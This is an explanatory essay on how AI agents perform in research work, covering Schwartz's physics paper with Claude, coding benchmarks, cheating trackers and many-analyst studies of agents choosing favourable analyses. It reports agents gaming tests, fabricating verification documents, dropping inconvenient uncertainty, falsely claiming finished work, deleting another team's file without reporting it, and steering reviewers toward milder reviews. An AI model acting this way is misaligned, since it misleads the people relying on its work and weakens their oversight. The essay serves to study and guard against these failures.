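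When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. The usual approximations break down at a kink in this distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that holds there. He chose this problem because physicists understood the principles and he was confident that he could solve it himself, so he could check every step. When he asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, they all failed.

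Claude worked through a detailed plan, but it said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day it had written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right, and the plots agreed with a simulation.

Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. He had asked for a band around the curve that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude had dropped one because it judged it too large, then smoothed the curve. When he asked it to verify its formulas, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. After a few days of corrections, Claude found nothing more when asked in general terms to look for mistakes.

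The most serious error remained in an equation near the start of the paper, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Every later result depended on this equation, and Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The equation looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first too. He needed hours to work out what was wrong, but Claude fixed it after one short instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles.

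Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks are standard in the field, such as whether the new result reduces to a known one in a simpler case. Claude completed each check in about five minutes, and each one exposed more bugs. Getting the results right took about a week, and the whole project went through more than 110 drafts.

Schwartz concluded that Claude worked at the level of a second-year graduate student and that judging its accuracy required an expert. He estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, and that AI had made his research ten times faster. His own figures imply a speedup of about six to eleven times, and they depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

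Critics thought Schwartz made too much of one success. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, notes that Schwartz is somewhat biased, since his essay appears on Anthropic's website and recommends a paid subscription. Natelson also argues that these tools work best in well-explored areas, and a colleague found them much less effective on less familiar problems. One commenter on the post pointed to the constant corrections and asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before one worked.

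The objection to the claim about speed is fair. The account of the errors is more convincing, because an enthusiast had little reason to exaggerate them. He had also picked a problem he could solve, and someone who couldn't have derived the central equation might well have published the wrong one. The software teams in the field report by Li and colleagues also found they couldn't rely on an agent's own claim of success.

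Schwartz corrected Claude for overlooking errors, presenting guesses as derivations, making plots match without getting the physics right, and reporting checks it had not done. These four failures need different remedies. For example, asking an agent to be honest won't reveal an error it hasn't noticed.

### Not noticing an error

The best measurement of how often agents overlook their own errors comes from software development. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks that each required building a feature and then extending it in one or more stages. Hidden tests checked each stage, but the agents never saw the results and continued from whatever code they had written. A data analysis has a similar structure when an agent cleans a dataset, builds variables from it and then runs regressions on them.

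The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. Early errors caused much of the drop. The agents' new code passed its hidden tests 70.2% of the time after a successful stage, compared with 22.6% after a failed one.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The rate was almost the same for Opus 5.5 (95.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (95.6%). Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection seems to be the main difficulty. AI models made these judgements from the agents' logs, but a researcher who labelled a sample of 60 cases without seeing the models' answers agreed with them in 56.

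The agents' own tests were a weak guide to whether their code was correct. The code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the last test the agent ran had passed, and 45.2% of the time when it had failed. Many of the agents' tests contained the same misunderstanding as the code. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which an agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the instructions had explicitly stated the behaviour that the code got wrong.

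Some agents don't even run the program they have written. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. These are older models. Running a program also only catches errors that show up in its output.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A guess does little harm if the agent labels it as one. In the draft, Schwartz found guesses that Claude had presented as derivations. He eventually added a standing instruction to show each calculation or write "I don't know", but found that such instructions helped only a little, and not enough.

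In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports a similar pattern in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models almost never expressed doubt about the quality of their work. When they failed, they tended to blame something outside their control, and they often called a difficult result impossible without good reason.

Wang and colleagues' agents also guessed at the cause when their own tests failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but it did so in only 23 of those cases. Some of the explanations were probably right, because the code often passed the hidden tests anyway.

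An agent could make the same kind of guess about the restaurants in Card and Krueger's study. If 19 of the 410 restaurants dropped out of its analysis, it might write that they had closed. That explanation is plausible but wrong, because only six restaurants had closed permanently, and the agent could have checked this with a single command.

### Satisfying the test instead of the purpose

An agent can also pass a test without producing what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent a working table component for websites and asked them to recreate it as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. One version ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote 222 tests of how the table behaves when someone sorts it, selects rows or resizes columns. The tests ran on a demonstration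 page, which was supposed to use the new library.

In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and they delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. One of these agents never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. The libraries from the other eleven runs each passed 221 or 222.

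In seven of those eleven runs, however, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused, and the agent had put the behaviour directly into the demonstration page instead. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the page had its own copy. When they did the same to a Claude library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. GPT-5.5 built to pass the tests in this way in five of its six runs with access, and Claude did so in two of six.

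Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating. The tests were fair, and a correct library would have passed them all. They leave open whether the agents recognized that they were missing the point of the task. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it recognized this. The experiment covered 18 runs on one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

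Something similar could happen in research if a lab asks for a reusable function that calculates full-time equivalents but checks only the final table. The agent might do the calculation separately in the script that makes the table. The table could then be right even if the function is wrong, and the error would appear in the next paper that uses the function.

Other agents break explicit rules or tamper with the scoring. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The figures for the Claude, Grok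 and older Gemini models below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

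The differences are large enough to matter when a researcher chooses a model. But a low cheating rate doesn't mean that an agent judges its work well. Opus 5.5 rarely cheated, yet in Wang and colleagues' benchmark it overlooked nearly all of its earlier errors.

### Misreporting the work

Three of the GPT-5.5 runs in Ma and colleagues' experiment ended with a message that described a complete library, although major parts were missing or unused. One message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts, but the agent had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. A user who read only the message and the test score would have had no reason to inspect the code.

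Sometimes an agent has the correct information but leaves it out. Greenblatt asked one to set up new computers with an existing script. The script reported errors, but the agent replied that the job was done. It acknowledged the failure only after Greenblatt found that the computers didn't work and asked about it. In another case, an agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. It showed him a sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it as soon as he asked whether it noticed any issues.

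Asking an agent whether it broke the rules doesn't always get an accurate answer, though. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested sometimes took forbidden shortcuts. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge this, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

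These results may differ because the questions were different. Greenblatt usually asked about a particular piece of work, such as whether the agent had completed all the instructions. Schwartz also had more success when he challenged a specific term in an equation than when he asked for a general check. A researcher will probably learn more by asking how many rows a script dropped, and where it printed that number, than by asking whether the analysis is correct.

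### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Greenblatt thinks these habits come mainly from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and developers reinforce the behaviour that scores well. If the grader can't tell a finished task from one that only looks finished, both get the same reward. Skipping a difficult part without mentioning it may score better than trying it and visibly failing. Over many tasks, the model would learn what Greenblatt calls "apparent-success-seeking". He doesn't think current models do this as part of a deliberate plan.

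Some evidence supports this explanation. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods have a substantial influence. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But Greenblatt infers the cause from how the finished models behave, and Ma and colleagues, who saw similar behaviour, regard the role of training as an open question.

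A more benign explanation is that agents try too hard to finish, which Anthropic calls overeagerness. An agent that can't complete a task by the permitted route keeps trying until something works. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, which means gaming a score. The complaints are unverified, and people can only report what they notice. Users would easily notice a deleted folder, but they may never notice that an uncertainty band is too narrow.

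Overeagerness also can't explain why agents stop early, since an agent that was simply too persistent would keep working. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large tasks undone and claimed to have finished. When a reviewing agent objected, Opus 4.5 sometimes cited nonexistent time constraints. Both explanations could be partly right, since training that rewards finished tasks could encourage forbidden shortcuts as well as false claims of completion.

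If the problem is excessive persistence, better models might learn when to stop. The rates of around 1% for OpenAI's newest models are encouraging, but AISI's tests showed little progress across three earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, chance could explain these differences.

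In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. These estimates were for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models of the time. Such problems appear most often near the limit of what a model can do, so results on a fixed set of tasks can improve while users who give newer models harder work see much less improvement.

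### Work that is hard to check

Greenblatt mainly argues that agents do worst where their work is hard to check. A program can measure whether code runs faster, so a grader can reward real improvement. An argument about what a result means is much harder to grade, especially if experts would disagree. Training then rewards whatever persuades the grader, and users don't notice the problem because they also find such arguments hard to judge. Greenblatt found that agents barely seemed to try on conceptual questions and often produced text that only sounded good.

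The evidence for this is mostly one experienced user's impressions. Greenblatt runs agents for long periods on unusually difficult tasks. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The claim is also hard to test, because someone has to check the work to count the errors.

Wang and colleagues gave agents tasks with explicit requirements that a program could test, and the agents still overlooked nearly all of their earlier errors. So agents can judge their work poorly even when it is easy to check, but in that case someone else can find the errors. In Schwartz's project, comparing the plots with a simulation was easy, but finding the faulty equation took an expert several hours.

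The argument matters especially for AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The answers to some of its central questions are very hard to check, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had the opportunity to seize power. Capabilities research, which makes models more capable, has clearer measures of success, such as scores on programming tasks. If agents are more useful for work that is easy to measure, they will speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

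Greenblatt thinks this difference is modest for now, but expects it to grow as companies fix the problems that matter most to their customers. He also expects that people will eventually have to leave nearly all safety research to AI systems, which would then have to do well on the kind of work they currently do worst. AISI warns that successful cheating would be especially dangerous in safety research, because success there is hard to verify.

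In safety research, this concern is greater for an argument that a future system will be safe than for an experiment on how often a model cheats, because a second team can rerun the experiment and compare the numbers. A well-written but mistaken argument could persuade the people who decide whether to release the system.

### Does a second agent help?

A second agent doesn't have to defend the first one's work, and it may have different weaknesses. Schwartz had Claude write out its calculations in detail and gave them to GPT and Gemini to check. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude had gotten wrong. Schwartz treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few cases where they had all missed the same terms.

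Adding reviewers may help little if they share the agent's misconceptions. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of an agent's analyses contain an error and each reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the agent and the reviewers make mistakes independently, 2% of the analyses still contain an error after one review and 0.4% after two. If half of the errors come from a misconception that every model shares, the reviewers miss those and catch 80% of the rest, so 6% of the analyses still contain an error after one review and 5.2% after two.

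The reviewer can also be misled by the first agent's account. Greenblatt found that separate reviewers gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. In one case, he asked a model to merge several solutions, one of which scored well only because it cheated. The model didn't clearly flag this until he asked.

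Reviews worked better when Greenblatt named the type of cheating to look for. He also told reviewers not to trust existing descriptions of the work. A researcher can similarly give the reviewer the data, the code and the original question, but withhold the first agent's summary. Even then, a reviewer will usually approve an analysis that is valid but that the first agent chose because it gave a favourable result.

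Reviewers do much better when they have evidence the first agent didn't have. In Wang and colleagues' study, three AI models with access to the hidden tests and the correct code judged whether an earlier defect had caused each failed stage. Their majority verdict matched the researcher's in all 90 cases that both assessed.

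## What happens when the agent chooses the analysis?

Agents that analyze the same data can reach opposite conclusions, as human researchers can. When the request is neutral, their results mostly fall in the same range as those of human teams. But an agent that has to try many analyses and report one tends to report a result that fits the view in its instructions. Reviewers find no major error in most of these analyses.

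### Seventy-three teams, one hypothesis

In a many-analysts study, researchers independently test the same hypothesis on the same data, so any differences between their results come from their analyses. In one of the largest, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies.

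Every team received answers from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people whether the government should be responsible for things such as jobs, health care and pensions. The data covered 31 countries and came with two measures of immigration, the share of immigrants in a country's population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow). All the researchers would become coauthors whatever they found, so they had little reason to prefer a striking result.

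The teams that produced numbers estimated 1,253 statistical models. A quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

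Breznau and colleagues then tried to find what caused the differences. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, but the decisions they could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The team members' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%.

Critics thought this made the disagreement look worse than it was. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) reported that 90% of the standardized estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly every team found an effect close to zero, and they disagreed mainly about whether it was significant. *Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) accepted that the effects were small, but noted that many teams had still declared the hypothesis supported.

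Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. Six policy areas and two measures of immigration give twelve combinations, and immigration might well affect support for pensions differently from support for unemployment benefits. The teams' results are therefore better evidence that a loosely worded question has many answers than that researchers disagree about the answer to a precise one.

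It is also unclear how much the researchers' politics mattered. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the results and found that ideology influenced them, with pro-immigration teams estimating more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, adds that teams with strong views in either direction used methods that other participants rated lower. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. After they corrected it, the association was no longer significant.

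### Agents in place of the teams

A study like this takes dozens of teams and months or years of coordination, while agents can repeat one with much less effort. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents nearly 5,000 times on three datasets. One came from an earlier many-analysts study, in which 20 of 29 human teams found that soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Another came from METR's trial of AI assistance for programmers. The third combined decades of US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their political label more closely.

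The prompt told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which answers much of Engzell's objection. The agents still had to clean the data and choose control variables and a statistical model. Independent runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions, and on the election surveys even the sound analyses differed on whether the effect was positive or negative. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports that Gao and Xiao found that agents also disagreed when they tested the same hypotheses about market quality on the same New York Stock Exchange data.

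Some of the disagreement could come from bad work, since the models were older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3. To filter out bad work, Bertran and colleagues had another model audit the full record of every run. It rejected a third of them, for example because the agent had made up its results or estimated the wrong quantity. The remaining runs still varied widely.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They gave some agents a neutral prompt and told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. They told two further groups to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, one within conventional practice and the other more aggressively. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most aggressive prompt than with the most sceptical one on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on METR's data. Calling the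 hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt, compared with 23% of those with the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it.

### Choosing a method and reaching a verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question from the 73-team study to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. They distinguish between an analyst's decisions about method, such as which countries to study and which regression to run, and choosing a rule for turning the resulting estimates into a yes-or-no verdict.

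Suppose an agent runs one regression for each of the six policy areas. All six estimates are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but only two are significant. If the decision rule requires at least four significant negative estimates, the hypothesis fails. If the rule requires only one, or counts negative estimates regardless of significance, the hypothesis passes. The regressions are the same under each rule, so someone who reruns the code will get the same numbers and may not notice that the conclusion depended on the rule.

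Each agent ran 20 times with each of three prompts. The neutral prompt contained only the task. The second prompt opened with a statement that the agent was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt instead included an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

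| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed some of the agents' methods, but not in the ways that had separated anti-immigration teams from the others in the human study. Neither agent's average estimate changed much, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could be due to chance.

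The confirmatory prompt raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive from 10% to 90%. The share of significant negative estimates in an average run rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code was partly just following instructions, since the prompt had asked for supportive results. But someone who looked only at the estimates would see almost no effect from the prompt.

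Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that didn't set a rule in advance for what would count as support. Claude Code set such a rule in 11 of 20 plans with the neutral prompt and in eight of 20 with the confirmatory prompt. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Eighteen of the confirmatory runs supported the hypothesis but only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it too. With the neutral prompt, both supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule.

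A written rule gives little protection if the agent can choose a lenient one or replace it later. In one run, the agent planned to test an index of all six policy areas. When that test wasn't significant, it switched to counting individual results, which was a looser standard. In another run, the agent adopted a rule only after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. Researchers can remove this freedom by setting the rule themselves before the agent sees any results.

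Human researchers also interpret similar numbers differently. In the 73-team study, the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. But nobody gave those teams a confirmatory prompt, so the study can't show whether people would have responded to one as Claude Code did.

### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that beliefs in the prompt could also change the estimates. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees. These concern the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the ratio between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

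Each question had two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist's views included in the agent's instructions. One immigration persona wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other wanted them relaxed. The coffee personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. For the social media and gut bacteria questions, one persona believed there was an effect and the other doubted it. Every persona ended with the same request to analyze the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

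The agents ran in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and planned the next ten. At the end, each agent had to choose one of its 100 models to report as its main finding. With 20 agents for each persona on each question, the experiment produced 160 reported analyses.

On immigration, the two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions, each in line with its persona. Their estimates of the change in support for welfare with a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Miao and colleagues calculated a difference of 2.8 points between human teams with opposing views, so the gap between the agents was 72% as large. On the other questions, pro-coffee agents reported more favourable effects than anti-coffee agents, and believers reported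 larger effects than sceptics.

The 72% figure is less certain than the gap between the agents because it relies on human results from the reanalysis that Auspurg and Brüderl criticize. If opposing human teams didn't reliably differ, the figure means little. The agents also differed far more in statistical significance. The average gap in their Z statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

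To find out how much of the gap came from the choice of analysis, Miao and colleagues randomly shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 percentage points that can only have come from the agents' choices. This was only 40% of the original gap, perhaps because real data contain more patterns for agents to find, such as different results for the stock and flow of immigrants.

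Miao and colleagues then checked the quality of the analyses. An agent first repaired errors in the statistical inference, and GPT-5.4 then checked for any mistake serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), at similar rates for opposing personas, and the gaps above come from those 137. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that an AI had written them. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three found no major error.

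These reviews show that few of the analyses contained obvious blunders, but the reviewers often disagreed about which ones did. GPT-5.4 and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). If GPT-5.4 also passed 86% of these 40, they would be expected to agree about 70% of the time by chance, given how often each passed an analysis.

Even a perfect reviewer could have missed the bias, because the reviewers saw a summary of only one of the 100 analyses the agent had tried. Journal referees are usually in the same position.

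### How a belief reaches the result

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see where the bias arose. In the first round, opposing personas produced nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them then grew from round to round as the agents tried different kinds of analysis, which the team calls exploration. It grew again at the end, when each agent selected a main finding that fitted its persona better than the average model from its last round did. Exploration and this final selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

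An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent each ran a simple regression that compared all the countries together, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent wrote that other differences between countries probably distorted the result, and planned to compare each country with itself over time instead. A careful economist might raise the same objection, but the analysis was biased because the objection was raised only when the result was unwelcome.

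The objection didn't reliably help the pro-immigration side, because comparisons within countries were somewhat more likely to give a negative result. But an agent with nine more rounds can try something else when a step doesn't work. The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Analyses using the flow of immigrants tended to give positive results, while those using the stock tended to give negative ones. The pro-immigration agents had more than twice the odds of using the flow.

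An agent can select a result without any such reasoning. Miao and colleagues pooled the models from both personas and a neutral one, and 4,392 passed review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate. An agent that drew 100 models at random from those that passed would have around 29 positive ones to choose from, and could report any of them without making a mistake in the analysis itself.

The pooled models also seem to contradict the 73-team study, where the recorded decisions explained almost none of the variation. With the pooled models, a program shown only the choices behind one positive and one negative estimate could tell which was which 92% of the time. But predicting whether an estimate is positive is easier than predicting its size, and the agents described their choices in a standard form. The test may also have been too easy, because Miao and colleagues assigned individual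 models to training or testing, so near-copies from the same agent could appear in both.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Using the same survey, Miao and colleagues found that a belief in the prompt was enough to change the estimates, but Alizadeh and colleagues found that it wasn't. Bertran and colleagues saw only modest effects from describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions for *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* To p-hack is to try several analyses and report one because its result is favourable. According to Miao and colleagues, neutral requests and requests that favoured one direction moved the estimates in that study little, but explicit pressure could get the agents to inflate them.

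In the first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment, a belief made almost no difference either, which makes the results easier to reconcile. The gap appeared only as agents saw their results and kept searching, and their instructions encouraged this in ways that the other experiments did not. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the start of the prompt, while Miao and colleagues told each agent to "approach empirical analysis from this perspective" and to recall its perspective at the start of every round. Miao and colleagues accurately describe this as stating a belief without asking for any particular result, but it is a stronger push than a single sentence.

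The experiments also measured different things. Miao and colleagues looked at the one model that each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, which hides any selection among them. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which would probably give a smaller gap even if the agents behaved identically.

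The difference between models is a less likely explanation, though it may play a part. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex and GPT-5.4. The gaps also appeared when they specified the exact quantity to estimate, so they didn't depend on a loosely worded question. But none of these experiments varied the reminders, the repeated search and the forced choice separately, so we don't know their relative importance.

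A researcher who mentions a hypothesis once probably does little harm. Working with an agent for a whole afternoon may be riskier, even if nobody asks it to cheat. A researcher who accepts welcome results, questions unwelcome ones and keeps asking for another version of the analysis repeatedly reminds the agent of the preferred answer and extends the search through possible analyses.

### Uniform research or any answer on demand?

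These experiments are relevant to two opposite worries. One is that research could become too uniform if everyone relies on the same few models, with the same questionable choice appearing in hundreds of papers. The other is that people could get whatever conclusion they want if agents can defend almost any analysis.

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that their results count against the worry about uniformity, since Codex tried about as many models per run as a human team and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many. But these counts don't show how much the models differed. The researchers also measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of method decisions they shared by the number that either used. For a typical pair, this was about 45% among the human teams and in Claude Code's runs, but 70% in Codex's. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled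 the human teams.

The agents were more thorough than people in some respects. All of their plans compared immigration figures from different sources, which none of the human plans mentioned. But the agents included Eastern Europe less often. A quarter of the human teams included it, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. If Eastern Europeans respond to immigration differently, twenty papers written with Codex could agree with one another and still fail to detect the difference.

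Agents also do not settle on a single best analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot study in which agents analyzed data, reviewed one another's reports and then read the five best-rated ones. Their results still varied. Each model had stable preferences for particular measures, so much of the variation was between models rather than between runs of the same model. If most researchers in a discipline used one model, their results would therefore understate how much reasonable analyses can disagree. Such concentration is plausible, since most of the agent users in Anthropic's survey already used Claude Code.

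The worry about flexibility is better supported, although "any conclusion" is an exaggeration. Most of these experiments used questions on which researchers already disagreed, and on immigration nearly all the estimates were close to zero, where a small change in method can reverse the sign. A large effect would hold up under many more choices of method. Specifying the method precisely also leaves less room for results to vary. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it when they saw good reason to, the estimates clustered around the team's original result.

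Both problems could occur in the same field. Researchers who make a neutral request might get similar analyses, which would look like a consensus, while anyone who disliked the answer could search for another. The search is the more serious problem for a disputed question, because it is cheap and readers can't detect it from the report. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 would cost about $34. Uniformity is easier to detect, because a reader can repeat the analysis with a different model.

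A human researcher's discarded analyses usually leave no trace, but an agent's harness can record every one. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, researchers can also reset an agent and replay it on resampled data, which lets them estimate how much the agent's search influenced the result.

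## Can a result be corrected for the agent's search?

A result can sometimes be corrected for the agent's search. If the agent worked from a fixed prompt, researchers can rerun it on parts of the data, measure how strongly it favours analyses that look significant, and raise the p-value accordingly. In simulations without real effects, this cut the rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. But the correction takes hundreds or thousands of reruns and misses some real effects. Fixing the analysis in advance or holding back part of the data takes less computation, though both leave the agent less freedom.

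### How a search produces significant results

Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist. Each test has a 95% chance of giving a p-value above 0.05, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, at least one result looks significant. An article that reports only that result looks the same as one about a single planned test.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a milder form of the problem, in which someone runs only one test but looks at the data first and lets it shape the details of the analysis. Suppose an economist looks at the restaurant survey, notices that full-time jobs grew more than part-time jobs in New Jersey, and tests only full-time jobs. With different data, the same economist would have tested part-time jobs, so a striking result could have arisen by chance in either of two ways.

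Gunsilius and colleagues work out a simple case in which an agent chooses between two analyses, picking the first with a probability of one minus that analysis's p-value. It therefore picks the first 97% of the time when the p-value is 0.03 and 40% of the time when it is 0.60. If there is no effect, the results it reports from the first analysis will be significant at the 5% level 9.75% of the time, nearly twice the 5% there should be.

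Statisticians call methods for this situation selective inference. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews them and argues for guarantees that hold conditional on the selection. For an agent, this would mean that if there is no effect, a particular analysis gives a significant result on at most 5% of the datasets for which the agent chooses it.

### Four agents and an effect that did not exist

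To find out how strongly agents select, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment-support scheme, each with 2,000 participants. The scheme had no effect on anything. Each trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after 6 and 12 months. The agent could choose the outcome, the group of participants and the control variables. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

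| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Tests the agent counted (median) | Corrected for its own tests | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant finding. Opus 5.5 counted the most tests but had the fewest false findings, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how strongly an agent selects.

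The individual analyses were sound, and the excess significant results came from choosing which analysis to report. When the researchers took scripts that agents had written in a related simulation and ran them on new data without effects, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

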